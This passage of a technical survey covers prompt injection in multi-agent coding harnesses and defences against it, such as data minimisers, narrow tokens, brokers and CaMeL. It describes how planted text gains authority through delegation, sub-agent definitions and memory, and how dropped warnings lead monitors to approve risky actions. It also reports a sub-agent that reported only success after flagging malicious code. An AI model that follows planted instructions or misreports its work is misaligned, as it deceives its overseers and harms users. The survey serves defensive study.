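The paper's headline success rate, a mean of 97.3% after escalation, counts only attempts in which the orchestrator had already delegated the task. The mean includes three harnesses that were tested again with this review. The reported averages imply about 204 attempts in total, of which about 122 led to a delegation and 117 succeeded. About 57% of all attempts therefore succeeded, and most failures occurred before any sub-agent received the task. Without the review, Claude Code's orchestrator delegated the task in only about a third of attempts. This is a real obstacle to the attack, but planted text stays in a repository, where many orchestrators can read it.

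He and colleagues attribute the high success rate to the text's rise in rank, but delegation also gives the sub-agent a short task without the surrounding text that might have made it suspicious. In one test, a Codex orchestrator read a server program, recognised that it would let a stranger run commands, and refused to start it. A sub-agent on the same model received only the task and started the server. The planted text was also worded differently from the text in the three comparison methods. Giving the sub-agent an identical message marked as tool output would have shown how much the rank itself contributed.

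### Text that becomes a system prompt

The effect lasts longer when planted text is saved in the definition of a custom sub-agent. A developer normally writes this definition, and the harness uses it as the system prompt each time the sub-agent starts. If an agent follows a suggestion in a file and saves text from that file in a definition, the text moves from tool-level to system-level authority.

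In the release task, the orchestrator might save a definition for the code editor that includes an instruction to upload the test results. The company could find and delete the line in the library's instructions the next day, but the definition would remain. When the engineer prepared another release months later, the code editor would start with the upload among its standing instructions, which rank above anything in the delegation message.

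He and colleagues tested two versions of this attack. In one, the sub-agent's system prompt stated the harmful step openly. The attack worked in 55 of 117 combinations of objective, harness and permission setting. It achieved all 13 objectives in OpenCode and none in Claude Code, which refused the step because it was unrelated to the task but did not identify the instruction as malicious. These results are better evidence that rank matters, because the harmful step was stated openly and the same harnesses had resisted most of the attacks at the tool level.

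In the other version, the system prompt referred to harmful code in a separate file, and the attack succeeded at least once in each of the 117 combinations. The mean success rate was 80.3% per attempt, but this too counts only attempts made after the definition was installed. In Claude Code with permission review on, installing the definition worked 46.2% of the time and the later step 76.5%. If the two are independent, the whole attack would succeed about 35% of the time.

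Text can also gain authority without delegation. Some harnesses let an agent store a long-term goal or schedule a task, then send the stored text back to the agent as a user message. In four tests of these features, on Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, the attacks again reached all 13 objectives. A company that switches off sub-agents therefore still has to check what its harness stores and reloads.

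### Where harnesses place text, and how vendors responded

Li and colleagues independently found the same problem in 12 harnesses, including Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI. They confirmed 282 sources from which a harness takes text that someone else could influence, such as memory files, tool descriptions and settings. Text from 183 of these sources enters the context at the system level, and text from only 30 enters at the tool level.

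A source's authority also depends on the harness. Codex and Claude Code treat a project's instruction file as a user message, while OpenCode, Qwen Code and several others place it at the system level. Moving a project from Claude Code to OpenCode could therefore give the same file more authority.

The researchers found 1,761 routes by which text could move to a higher rank or to a place where it would last longer. They tested each with a harmless instruction, such as adding a tag to the answer. After the agent had copied the instruction to the new place, they deleted the original, so the agent could only follow the copy, and restarted the agent with an unrelated task. With GPT-5.5, the copied instruction reached the new context in 1,315 cases, and the agent followed it in 1,034.

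Li and colleagues reported their findings to the developers of all 12 harnesses. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged the findings, and the developers of Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline have released versions meant to reduce the risk. Li and colleagues do not report how well these versions resist attacks. Attacks by He and colleagues still worked on newer releases of Codex and Gemini CLI than those Li and colleagues tested, but those newer releases may have come out before the fixes.

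Li and colleagues also want vendors to publish a "context manifest" listing every source a harness reads, each source's rank, and how long its text persists. The company in the release task could use the manifest to see which files to protect from outside edits, but this would not stop an orchestrator from copying a sentence out of an unprotected file.

### False reports and instructions that copy themselves

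Text can also gain credibility on its way up to the orchestrator. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) planted fake error reports in files and web pages. A sub-agent that opened one of these files or pages passed the false error up to the orchestrator, which then had another agent run the attacker's program to fix the supposed problem.

The paper tested three frameworks with OpenAI and Google models from 2024. A malicious web page led the agents to run harmful code in 45% to 64% of cases, averaged across models, while ordinary prompt injection almost never worked. A plain average of the paper's results for each model gives 49% to 77%. In a smaller test on one framework, the agents sent personal data to the attacker in 3% to 65% of cases, depending on the models and whether the attacker's text was in a local file or on a web page.

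These attacks do not need a higher formal rank, because the orchestrator relies on its sub-agents to describe problems accurately and acts on their reports. Claude Code's header marks a return message as lacking the user's authority, which protects better against false instructions than against false facts. An orchestrator can correctly treat "the file will not open" as information without authority and still make a bad decision based on it.

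Useful information can also be lost when a sub-agent reports to the orchestrator. In several runs, a coding agent recognised that a program was malicious and wrote warnings into the code, but reported only success to the orchestrator, which then had the program run. Triedman and colleagues describe the sub-agents in such attacks as confused deputies whose reports the orchestrator trusts blindly.

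In an earlier study of sideways movement, *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) planted instructions that told each agent to repeat them to the next. MASLEAK later used this idea to extract system prompts. Stealing data this way required at least three agents: one to read the planted text, one to fetch the records and one to write the code that sent them out. When each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, self-copying instructions could continue down the chain, but those that did not copy themselves had difficulty getting past the second agent.

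That study used old models, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a long message containing instructions to repeat it is easy to notice. In He and colleagues' attacks, the orchestrator passes on what looks like an ordinary step of the task, which is harder for a model or a filter to recognise as an attack.

### How permissions change without an attacker

Ordinary summaries can also give a claim more authority than it deserves. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) examines what happens to a note saying that one agent has called an action authorised but nobody has verified this. Summaries omitted the warning that the claim was unverified in 10% to 13% of cases. Shorter notes written for an agent's memory omitted it in 36% to 90%, depending on the model. The claim that the action was authorised often remained.

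The missing warning had a large effect on monitors, which are models that decide whether to allow an action. The monitors judged 40 risky actions, such as giving a contractor temporary access to company data. Llama 3.1 8B approved 5% of these actions when the note said the authorisation was unverified, and 60% when it did not. For GPT-4o mini, approval rose from 48% to 99.5%. A few monitors approved nearly everything even with the warning, so preserving it would not have helped.

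*Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) reports a similar problem in agents that keep a lasting record of what they are allowed to do. The models that maintained the record created false permission for up to 45.4% of unauthorised requests. Agents that read a false permission in the record acted on it in 99.0% of trials.

This is close to He and colleagues' 97.3%, although the experiments were quite different. In both, the receiving agent almost always acted on authority that appeared valid. Checking the text before handing it over is therefore likely to be more useful than relying on the recipient's judgment.

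Suppose the engineer in the release task writes that the release notes may mention the flaw once the security team agrees. If the orchestrator shortens this to "the notes may mention the flaw", the writer receives a permission the engineer never gave. This is another form of the authority drift that Surapani and colleagues describe.

### Carrying provenance with the text

One remedy is to tell each agent where its text came from. Lee and Tiwari tried this by putting the sending agent's name in front of every message. The name alone reduced the success of their attacks by only 5%. When they also marked agents' text with special symbols, no attacks succeeded, and when they instead added an instruction not to alter the user's request, 3% did. However, they wrote these attacks by hand and acknowledge that automatically generated ones might get through.

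A name also identifies only the last sender. In the release task, the label "Orchestrator:" would be accurate for the request to upload the test results, but the code editor could not tell from it that the idea came from a stranger.

Labels written as ordinary text are also easy to lose when a model rewrites the message. In Hu's full test, approval of risky actions rose from 0–5% to 57–81% when a note passed through a summary and a memory step before reaching the monitor. In cases where the warning had disappeared, putting it back at the end of the note lowered approval by 15 to 27 percentage points, but approval remained well above the original level. One monitor also refused every legitimate request that carried the warning. Hu recommends storing the status as structured data attached to the claim, separate from the wording.

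The harness has the information to record whether each text came from the user, a file or another agent, but this is much easier for copied text than for a paraphrase. The orchestrator might write, "Correct the path check, test it with the library's sample archives and upload the results." The correction comes from the engineer, the sample archives from the library's documentation, and the upload from the stranger. The choice of file may be the orchestrator's own idea. All of these were in its context when it wrote the sentence, and the harness cannot trace each word to its source. Asking the model to name its sources may not help, because its answer could be wrong, just as a sub-agent's paraphrase in OMNI-LEAK hid the purpose of the planted instruction.

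*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) proposes a strict answer for notes that agents write to memory. A note gets the lowest trust level of any of its sources:

trust(note) = min(trust(source 1), …, trust(source *n*))

Rewording a stranger's text to look harmless then does not raise its level, because the label does not depend on the wording. A note can move to a higher level only if independent trusted sources support it.

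The same rule would often be too strict for delegation. Because the orchestrator has read the library's documentation, its whole message would drop to the tool level, including the engineer's request to fix the flaw. The code editor would then have no instruction with enough authority to act on. Giving the whole message user-level authority would bring back the original problem.

As a compromise, the harness could split the message, copying the engineer's own words into a part with user rank and putting quoted documents into another with tool rank. The orchestrator's own instructions would still need a rank, because the engineer never named the file to edit or the tests to run, and the orchestrator's job is to work out such steps. The memory proposal has a middle level for agents, between trusted and untrusted sources. A similar rank for delegation messages would be sensible, but the sub-agent's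 model would have to apply it, and models learn only a few ranks in training.

Software can also check an action against what the user originally allowed, without deciding who wrote each word. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) calls this rule "origin-bounded authority" and requires that every privilege used at a later step was granted at the start. It also covers actions that a user is allowed to cause but not perform directly, such as a payment that a bank makes on the user's order. In the same way, the engineer is allowed to have a new version published to the registry, even though only the orchestrator or the harness uses the key.

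*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends checking every privileged action when it happens and not treating another agent's output as proof of authorisation. Claude Code's auto mode makes one such check before handing a task to a sub-agent, because the task looks fully authorised once it is inside the sub-agent (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*).

Under such a rule, the code editor could not upload the test results, whatever its delegation message contained, because the engineer had allowed only a fix, tests and a release. But the engineer expressed this in a sentence or two, which someone has to turn into permissions that software can enforce. If a model does this after reading the library's documentation, the stranger's line could influence the permissions too. It is safer to set the permissions from the engineer's request alone, before any agent opens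 a file, and to ask the engineer if the work needs more permissions.

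## Giving each agent only the data and credentials it needs

Basing an agent's permissions on the engineer's request limits what the agent can do if it is misled. A company can likewise limit what the agent knows by choosing its data and credentials before it reads anything from outside.

### A filter between the data and the agent

*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues, 2024) introduced this design for personal assistants that talk to outsiders, for example to book a restaurant table. An ordinary assistant has the user's whole profile in its context and has to judge each request for information. An attacker can make sharing seem reasonable by inventing a new situation. In one example, the restaurant tells the assistant about an alien invasion, and the assistant reveals the user's age to protect the Earth.

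AirGapAgent divides the work between two models. The first, called the minimiser, reads the user's task *t* and full profile *U*, and selects the data that the task requires:

*U*ₘᵢₙ = *M*(*t*, *U*)

The second model talks to the restaurant and receives only *U*ₘᵢₙ. The restaurant's messages never reach the minimiser, so they cannot influence what it selects. An attack that fully compromises the second model can still extract only *U*ₘᵢₙ.

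The researchers tested the design on invented profiles. Each pair of numbers in the table shows the result without an attack, then the result with one.

| Model | Private data protected, ordinary agent | Private data protected, with minimiser | Needed data shared, ordinary agent | Needed data shared, with minimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 94.4% / 45.2% | 97.2% / 96.7% | 98.9% / 98.2% | 88.7% / 87.3% |
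| Gemini Pro | 95.7% / 37.6% | 97.6% / 92.0% | 74.1% / 98.7% | 65.5% / 81.6% |
| GPT-4 | 93.8% / 31.4% | 97.0% / 86.8% | 79.6% / 100% | 78.9% / 88.9% |
| Mistral Large | 88.9% / 34.8% | 95.7% / 90.9% | 87.1% / 96.4% | 83.2% / 89.6% |

These models are now old, and newer ones may resist such a crude attack. The design is still useful because it does not depend on the second model resisting the attack. But it also made the agent share less of the data that the task required, by about 10 percentage points with Gemini Ultra. Gemini Ultra had also labelled which data was appropriate to share, which probably favoured it in the comparison.

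### Separate agents for extracting, checking and answering

In *1-2-3 Check*, Li, Sun and colleagues divide the work among three agents. An extractor lists the events in a document, a checker classifies each as private or public, and an executor writes the answer. The researchers vary what the executor can see.

The main test used ConfAIde, a benchmark in which three people at a meeting discuss a secret about a fourth, who joins later. They also discuss matters that everyone needs to know. The agents have to write a summary for all the participants that leaves out only the secret.

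Each cell below gives three percentages: summaries that leaked the secret, summaries that omitted public information, and summaries with either fault.

| Arrangement | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 23.0 / 12.0 / 26.3 | 29.5 / 23.5 / 48.5 |
| One agent, told to work through the same steps | 2.0 / 32.5 / 34.0 | 3.0 / 27.5 / 29.5 |
| Three agents; private events marked; executor sees the transcript | 5.0 / 20.0 / 24.5 | 24.0 / 23.5 / 42.0 |
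| Three agents; private events marked; no transcript | 8.5 / 10.0 / 17.5 | 13.0 / 23.5 / 31.5 |
| Three agents; private events removed; executor sees the transcript | 15.0 / 9.0 / 23.5 | 3.0 / 19.5 / 20.5 |
| Three agents; private events removed; no transcript | 15.0 / 8.5 / 23.0 | 9.0 / 26.0 / 32.0 |

The paper's headline reduction of 18% is in percentage points, since GPT-4o's rate fell from 23% to 5%. The executor in that arrangement could still read the secret in the transcript, so the improvement came from clearer labels, not from withholding data. The summaries also omitted more public information, so the share that either leaked the secret or left out public information barely changed.

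Only the last arrangement filters everything the executor receives, because the executor sees neither the private events nor the transcript. It still leaked in 15% of cases with GPT-4o and 9% with Llama. Most of these leaks probably came from the checker labelling a secret as public, since the executor could otherwise only have guessed it.

The second benchmark, PrivacyLens, tests whether agents reveal private information when they take actions such as sending an email. With GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the three-agent arrangements raised the share of actions that protected private information by 15 to 19 percentage points. Helpfulness hardly changed, falling from 2.56 to 2.53 on a three-point scale.

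An earlier version of the study, *1-2-3 Check* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), found that a filter can also make an agent less reliable. In the GPT-4 test with private events removed, withholding the transcript from the executor raised omissions from 23% to 51% and leaks from 2% to 9%. With Llama 3 70B, omissions rose from 36% to 91.5%. The executor had been using the transcript to correct the checker's mistakes, and without it those mistakes went into the summary.

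### Fixed-format messages

Even with a filter on its data, an orchestrator that writes its delegation messages in free text can include anything in its own context. A developer can prevent much of this with a fixed format, which lists the fields a message may contain and the values each field accepts. The harness rejects any message that does not fit. The same method works for the messages sub-agents send back.

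The protection depends on how narrow the fields are. A field with eight permitted values carries at most three bits, so an agent limited to one such field per message would need at least 43 messages to send out a random 128-bit key. A "notes" field that accepts 500 characters could carry the whole key at once. Even a narrow field can reveal a secret through a valid value, such as the name of the changed file in the release task.

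The main disadvantage is that an agent cannot report something the developer did not foresee. Suppose the code editor's fix passes every test but stops the package from opening some older archives. If the return message can contain only the test result, the orchestrator will publish the package. A "needs review" field would help, provided the harness sends the code editor's explanation to the engineer and not to the other agents.

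The *1-2-3 Check* results give a rough idea of what such messages lose. The extractor listed the time, place and people for each event. In the earlier version, omissions rose sharply when the executor had only these lists. In the later version, GPT-4o did no worse without the transcript. Neither version compares a fixed format with free text that carries the same information, so the format may not be what caused the losses.

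### Why models should not hold credentials

A model that holds a password has to judge every request for it. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with invented account details and phishing pages, which imitate a real service to collect passwords. All seven, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Luna, sent account data to these pages, even when the user had only asked them to sort an inbox.

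Agents could avoid these leaks by refusing to log in anywhere, but that would also stop legitimate work. In tests where the user asked the agent to log in, providing a list of trusted addresses and instructions to check against it reduced both leaks and needless refusals for most models. Keeping the password out of the model's context is safer still. According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), however, developers using many agent frameworks are instructed to store keys as unencrypted environment variables, which any program the agent runs may be able to read.

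### Passing on a weaker right

OAuth is a common standard for giving a program limited access to an account. The program receives a token, a string that it sends with each request, and the token's scope lists what the program may do. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, define a way to exchange one token for another. The standard covers software in general, but an orchestrator's harness could use it like this:

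1. The harness sends the orchestrator's token to the authorization server, the service that issues tokens, and proves its own identity.
2. It specifies the service where the sub-agent will use the new token and the scope it wants.
3. The server checks the old token and its own policy, then issues a token with a narrower scope and a short life. In one of the standard's examples, the new token lasts 60 seconds.
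4. The harness attaches the new token to the sub-agent's request.
5. The service checks that the token is genuine, current, meant for that service and sufficient for the action.

The exchange does not by itself guarantee a weaker right. The authorization server's policy has to refuse scopes that the sub-agent should not have.

The new token can identify either the user alone or both the user and the sub-agent. If it identifies only the user, the service cannot tell the sub-agent from the user. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends identifying both so that the service has a record of who acted for whom. A token can also list earlier agents in the chain. This list helps with any later investigation, but Jones and colleagues require services to ignore it when deciding on access.

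*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar scheme with three tokens. One identifies the user and another describes the agent. The user signs the third, which refers to the other two and sets the limits and expiry date of the agent's authority.

Ordinary scopes may still be too broad. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example of a scope that lets an agent make transfers but cannot limit it to sending $100 to Bob. An extension to OAuth allows such limits, but each call then needs its own authorisation. For the release task, a token with a general "publish" scope would be much riskier than one limited to publishing a particular version of one package.

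### Narrowing a token without asking the server

With token exchange, every handover requires a request to the authorization server. A macaroon is a token that its holder can restrict without that request. Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher (2026), in *CAPMAS*, use macaroons for chains of agents. Their method relies on HMAC, a function that combines a secret with a piece of text to produce a code. In simplified form:

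sig₀ = HMAC(root secret, "request 123")

sig₁ = HMAC(sig₀, "projects only")

sig₂ = HMAC(sig₁, "read only")

The issuer creates sig₀ and gives it to the orchestrator. The orchestrator adds "projects only" and passes sig₁ to a manager agent, which adds "read only" and passes sig₂ to a database agent. The database agent can add another restriction, but it cannot remove "read only" because it would need sig₁, which it cannot work out from sig₂. The issuer knows the root secret, so it can recalculate the chain and detect any change to the list of restrictions.

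In tests by Surapani and colleagues, narrowing a token this way was 30 times faster than exchanging it. They point out that a restriction helps only if the service checking the token supports it. For example, if an orchestrator added "one use only", a service that does not count uses could not enforce it.

A simpler scheme, in which all agents sign permissions with the same key, is much weaker. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) explains that a valid signature then proves only that someone with the key wrote the permission. Any agent in the chain could give itself more rights and sign the permission again.

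These methods are also still new. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no production-ready standard lets every service in a long chain trace an agent's authority back to the person who granted it.

### How well narrow tokens work

Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, measured the effect of narrow access tokens separately from the models' behaviour. Five small models worked on 128 tasks with planted instructions. After each model chose an action, he submitted the same request with a broad token and with narrow ones.

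With the broad token, the service carried out a harmful action in 8.9% to 37.8% of cases, depending on the model, and with narrow tokens it never did. An action counted as harmful only if it fell outside the task's permissions, which the narrow tokens enforce, so the zero is unsurprising. It does show that a check outside the model can stop an action after planted text has led the model to attempt it.

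The check's effect on permitted work is more informative. The service never refused a permitted request. After a refusal, the models chose a safe next step in 54% to 100% of attempts, though Hagverdiyev did not check whether they finished the user's task. In a smaller test on AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 11 of 24 runs with broad permissions and none with narrow ones. The agents completed the user's task in only five runs with broad permissions and six with narrow ones, so the test gives little evidence about how narrow permissions affect usefulness.

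Narrow tokens also cannot stop an agent from misusing a permission its task requires. The code editor has to change the unpacking code, so a planted instruction could make it add a second flaw to the same file, and the token would allow the edit.

### A broker that uses the key

A broker is a program that holds a credential and adds it to an agent's requests, like the proxy in OpenAI's placeholder arrangement. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a broker for healthcare agents that also limits the frequency, destination and size of their requests.

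In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a broker that their company sells. A program in the agent's sandbox called the code-hosting service GitHub but could not find the key in its files, environment variables or outgoing request. Requests to other websites did not contain the key either. All 16 security checks passed. One connection failed because the broker put the key in the wrong part of the request, but this error did not expose the key.

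This small vendor test covers only whether the key stays secret. Kenney and colleagues acknowledge that a broker does little about a key that grants too many rights.

*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) proposes a broker that offers agents narrow actions instead of general access. The agent fills in a fixed-format request, and the broker checks it against a policy before using the key. The paper describes a prototype and a plan for testing it. The design is a sensible way to combine fixed formats with brokered credentials, because the same check limits both what the agent can send and what it can do.

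### The release task with narrow data and credentials

The company could set up the three sub-agents as follows.

| Sub-agent | Fields it receives | Fields it returns | Credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web researcher | The registry's name; the question "current publishing rules", from a fixed list | Accepted file formats; whether a signature is required; the address of the rules page | None |
| Code editor | The description of the flaw; the unpacking code and its tests; the branch name | Whether the tests passed; the identifier of the saved change; any further file it needs; "needs review", yes or no | A token for the source repository |
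| Writer of release notes | The version number; the release date; the changes that the company has cleared for publication | A draft of up to 200 words, which goes to the engineer | None; the harness saves the draft |

The writer's draft has to be free text, but the writer receives no information about how the flaw works. The web researcher doesn't even receive the information that the release concerns security. If a web page contains a planted instruction, the researcher has nothing confidential to send out, and the narrow return fields leave little room to pass the instruction on to the orchestrator.

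The orchestrator's own token covers the whole repository. The code editor's token gives it much less:

| Part of the token | Value |
|---|---|
| User | The engineer |
| Agent | The code editor |
| Service | The company's source repository |
| Permitted actions | Read and change two named files on one branch |
| Expiry | 15 minutes after issue |

The harness keeps this token and attaches it when the code editor reads or saves a file, so the token does not reach the model or the test program. If the repository cannot restrict a token to two files, a broker in front of it can enforce that limit. The sandbox contains only those two files and has no network access.

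A second broker holds the registry key. On Thursday, the orchestrator sends it the package name, the version number and the identifier of the saved change. The broker publishes only if all three match what the engineer approved. The web researcher and the writer cannot reach the broker.

If contributors can question the sub-agents, the company still has to decide which harmless answers are dangerous together.

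### Who decides what is needed

Filling in these tables by hand for every task would take too long. South and colleagues suggest that a model translate the user's request into precise rules, which the user approves and ordinary software enforces. They consider plain-language rules too ambiguous to enforce on their own, since two readers may disagree about what counts as "sensitive data".

Veski and colleagues use a small model to choose permissions automatically by comparing the user's request with descriptions of the available permissions. It found exactly the right set about 90% of the time, even with more than 3,100 possible operations. For the remaining requests, it could omit a needed permission, which may stop the work, or include one that the task does not need.

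Data minimisation also depends on how specifically the user describes the task. When Bagdasarian and colleagues gave AirGapAgent only the general area of a task, such as "health care", its average protection fell from 96.8% to 68.6%, even without an attack. An engineer who asks an agent to "sort out Thursday's release" gives a minimiser little information about which data the task requires.

Sometimes there is no single smallest permission. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) shows that a task can have two sufficient permissions, neither of which includes the other. For example, the code editor could read its test file with access either to one folder on every branch or to every folder on one branch. To choose between them, the company has to know which exposes more confidential material.

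### When the task changes

Suppose the code editor discovers that the faulty check is in a third file, which its token does not cover. The editor cannot extend the token itself. *AGENTCAP* (2026), a system for such chains of permissions, treats a request as invalid if an agent tries to pass on more rights than it holds, so the new right has to come from someone who already has it.

The orchestrator has it, but letting the orchestrator's model approve the request would defeat much of the purpose of limiting access, because a planted instruction could make the code editor ask for the settings file and a cooperative orchestrator might agree. AirGapAgent sends such requests to the user. In the release task, the harness could ask the engineer, showing the exact file name as well as the code editor's explanation.

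South and colleagues warn that people who are asked too many questions approve requests without reading them. The company could ask fewer questions by deciding in advance that the code editor may have any file in the archive-handling folder. The engineer would then see only unusual requests.

Withdrawing a right can be harder than adding one because, under *RFC 8693*, cancelling the original token does not automatically cancel tokens obtained from it. If the engineer calls off the release, the code editor could keep changing files until its token expires. *AGENTCAP* avoids this by checking every step of the chain for cancellation each time an agent uses a right. Without such a check, short expiry times are the main protection, but a long test run may outlast its token and need a new one.

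### When the filter is a model

A model that selects data makes some mistakes far more often than others. In a harder test of AirGapAgent, the minimiser always removed social security numbers when the task did not require them, but it removed the user's age only 50% of the time and exercise habits only 40%. The data it leaves in can also reveal what it takes out. For example, an email address often contains a name. A minimiser for the release task might likewise remove the registry key but leave a test called "reject unsafe paths".

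AirGapAgent also assumes that attackers cannot alter the user's stored data, which many companies cannot rely on. The attack in OMNI-LEAK began with a poisoned database record, and a minimiser that read the record could have followed the planted text too. A safer minimiser would select fields by seeing only their names, and ordinary software would copy the values. This works for a database with clearly named columns, but not for an email or a bug report, where a model has to read the text to find out what is confidential.

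Withholding too much information also causes problems. Even with a complete list of permitted fields, AgentLeak's message filter seemed to reduce task success slightly. If a filter withholds part of the flaw's description, the code editor may produce a fix that passes the tests but leaves the package vulnerable. The company should therefore test the finished work as well as count the leaks, and let the code editor request missing information through the engineer.

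## Tracking data through the system with labels: CaMeL and FIDES

Choosing an agent's data in advance does not control what the agent does with it. For example, the code editor needs the description of the flaw but could repeat part of it in its return message. Information-flow control deals with this by attaching labels to data. Ordinary software copies the labels to anything an agent produces from the data, and blocks a message if its labels exclude the recipient.

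### Secrecy labels and trust labels

The method comes from military computing. In the 1970s, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula turned the US Department of Defense's rules for classified documents into a formal model. In their model, users may not read documents above their own clearance or write to documents below it, so someone with access to secrets cannot copy them into a public file.

In 1976, Dorothy Denning generalised such levels to a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a lowest label that is at least as strict as both. The symbol ⊔ stands for this combined label. Anything that draws on several items gets the combination of their labels:

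label(result) = label(item 1) ⊔ … ⊔ label(item *n*)

With simple levels, this is just the strictest one. The company in the release task could use three.

| Level | Items | Sub-agents that may receive them |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The registry's publishing rules | All three |
| Internal | The version number; the release date; the changes approved for the notes | Writer and code editor |
| Secret | The description of the flaw; the changed code; the registry key | Code editor |

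The web researcher has the lowest clearance because anything it types into a search engine leaves the company. If the orchestrator writes a message that draws on the publishing rules and the release date, the message is labeled internal, and the harness delivers it to the writer but not to the web researcher. Adding a sentence about how the flaw works would make the message secret, and only the code editor could receive it.

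Each item also has a trust label. The engineer's request is trusted, a web page is untrusted, and so is anything that draws on both. The secrecy label determines who may receive an item, and the trust label determines whether it may influence an important action such as publishing.

Three levels are too coarse for this task, because they would let the code editor receive the registry key. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a finer secrecy label that lists an item's permitted readers. Only someone who may read both of two items may read a text that draws on both:

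readers(*x* and *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

Suppose only the orchestrator and the publishing program may read the key, and only the orchestrator and the code editor may read the flaw. Then a message that draws on both secrets can't be sent to either the program or the code editor.

### How one secret stops all delegation

Suppose the orchestrator runs a command whose output contains the registry key. Because the harness cannot trace the orchestrator's words to their sources, it has to treat everything the orchestrator writes from then on as derived from the key, to be safe. None of the three sub-agents is allowed to read the key, so the harness has to block every delegation message, even a plain question about publishing rules.

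Trust labels cause the same problem. Once the orchestrator has read a web page, everything it writes is labeled untrusted, and it can no longer publish the package.

This difficulty predates language models. In a 1969 scheme, a file took on the highest secrecy level of any file its user had open, so checking a word in a public dictionary while writing a secret report made the dictionary secret. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the result "label explosion", where all data ends up with every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything. It suggests replacing strict labels with estimates of how much an output reveals about each source, but estimates lack the certainty of strict labels.

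### Variables, quarantined readers and human approval

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed keeping untrusted text out of the main model's context. His design has two models and a controller, which is ordinary software. The privileged model can use tools and sees only trusted text, while the quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools.

If a user requests a summary of the latest email, the controller fetches the email and stores it in a variable, `$VAR1`. The privileged model receives only the variable's name and requests a summary of its contents. The quarantined model writes the summary, and the controller stores it as `$VAR2` and shows it to the user. An instruction planted in the email can corrupt the summary, but it never reaches a model that could act on it. The privileged model may receive the quarantined model's answer only if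 the controller can check it against a fixed list, such as a set of categories.

Variables can also hold secrets. As with OpenAI's placeholder, the orchestrator can use the registry key through a name such as `$KEY` without reading it, so its other messages don't get the secret label.

Some information has to cross a boundary. The release notes, for example, draw on internal data but have to become public on Thursday. The engineer can read the draft and approve changing its label from internal to public, a step security researchers call declassification. As with requests for extra access, this protects the company only if the engineer has few enough approvals to read each one carefully.

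### CaMeL

The quarantined model can still return false information. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send a document to Bob, whose address is in some meeting notes. An instruction planted in the notes can make the quarantined model return an attacker's address instead. The privileged model then follows its plan correctly, but the document goes to the attacker.

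Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind built CaMeL to close this gap, and described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It works as follows:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a complete program in a restricted form of the Python language. It has not yet seen any emails, files or web pages.
2. A special interpreter runs the program line by line. It records the source of each value, who may read the value and which other values it depends on. These records are the value's capabilities.
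3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, it calls the quarantined model and specifies the form of the answer, such as an email address.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the capabilities of the inputs against a security policy. It then runs the call, refuses it or asks the user.

In the example, the policy for sending email could require a trusted recipient. The address came from the notes, so the interpreter would prompt the user before sending the email. For the release task, the company could write a policy for the search tool that blocks any query derived from the description of the flaw.

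The privileged model's provider also receives only the user's request, not the files the program handles. Willison points out that the quarantined model can be smaller and run on the user's machine, which would keep private data there.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) state the guarantee in terms of control flow, meaning which tools run and in what order. Untrusted data can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it cannot add a new one. The policies limit what data each tool call may use.

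Tests on the *AgentDojo* benchmark show how many tasks CaMeL prevents an agent from completing. The benchmark has 97 ordinary tasks, such as managing email or making bank payments, and 629 security tests. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL on all of them. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran the 16 banking tasks three times each, with the policies on and off.

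| Test | Version of CaMeL | Harmless tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw*, all tasks | Adapted | 29.9% | 0 of 629 |
| Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | Policies off | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | Policies on | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| Garby and colleagues, MiMo-v2.5 | Policies off | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| Garby and colleagues, MiMo-v2.5 | Policies on | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

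Both sources tested a rival to their own system, so they had less reason to tune the rival. *SecureClaw*'s own method completed 60.8% of the tasks and let through 4 of the 629 attacks.

With the policies off, CaMeL still had its fixed program and its quarantined model, so these rows do not show an unprotected agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues compared CaMeL without policies to an unprotected agent on AssetOpsBench, in which an orchestrator gives industrial maintenance tasks to four sub-agents. CaMeL lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

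Two of the successful attacks in the banking tests show how a program can satisfy the guarantee and still be unsafe. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. The privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, and the file's text determined which branches ran. With the policies off, an attacker who could edit the file could therefore use any tool.

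### FIDES

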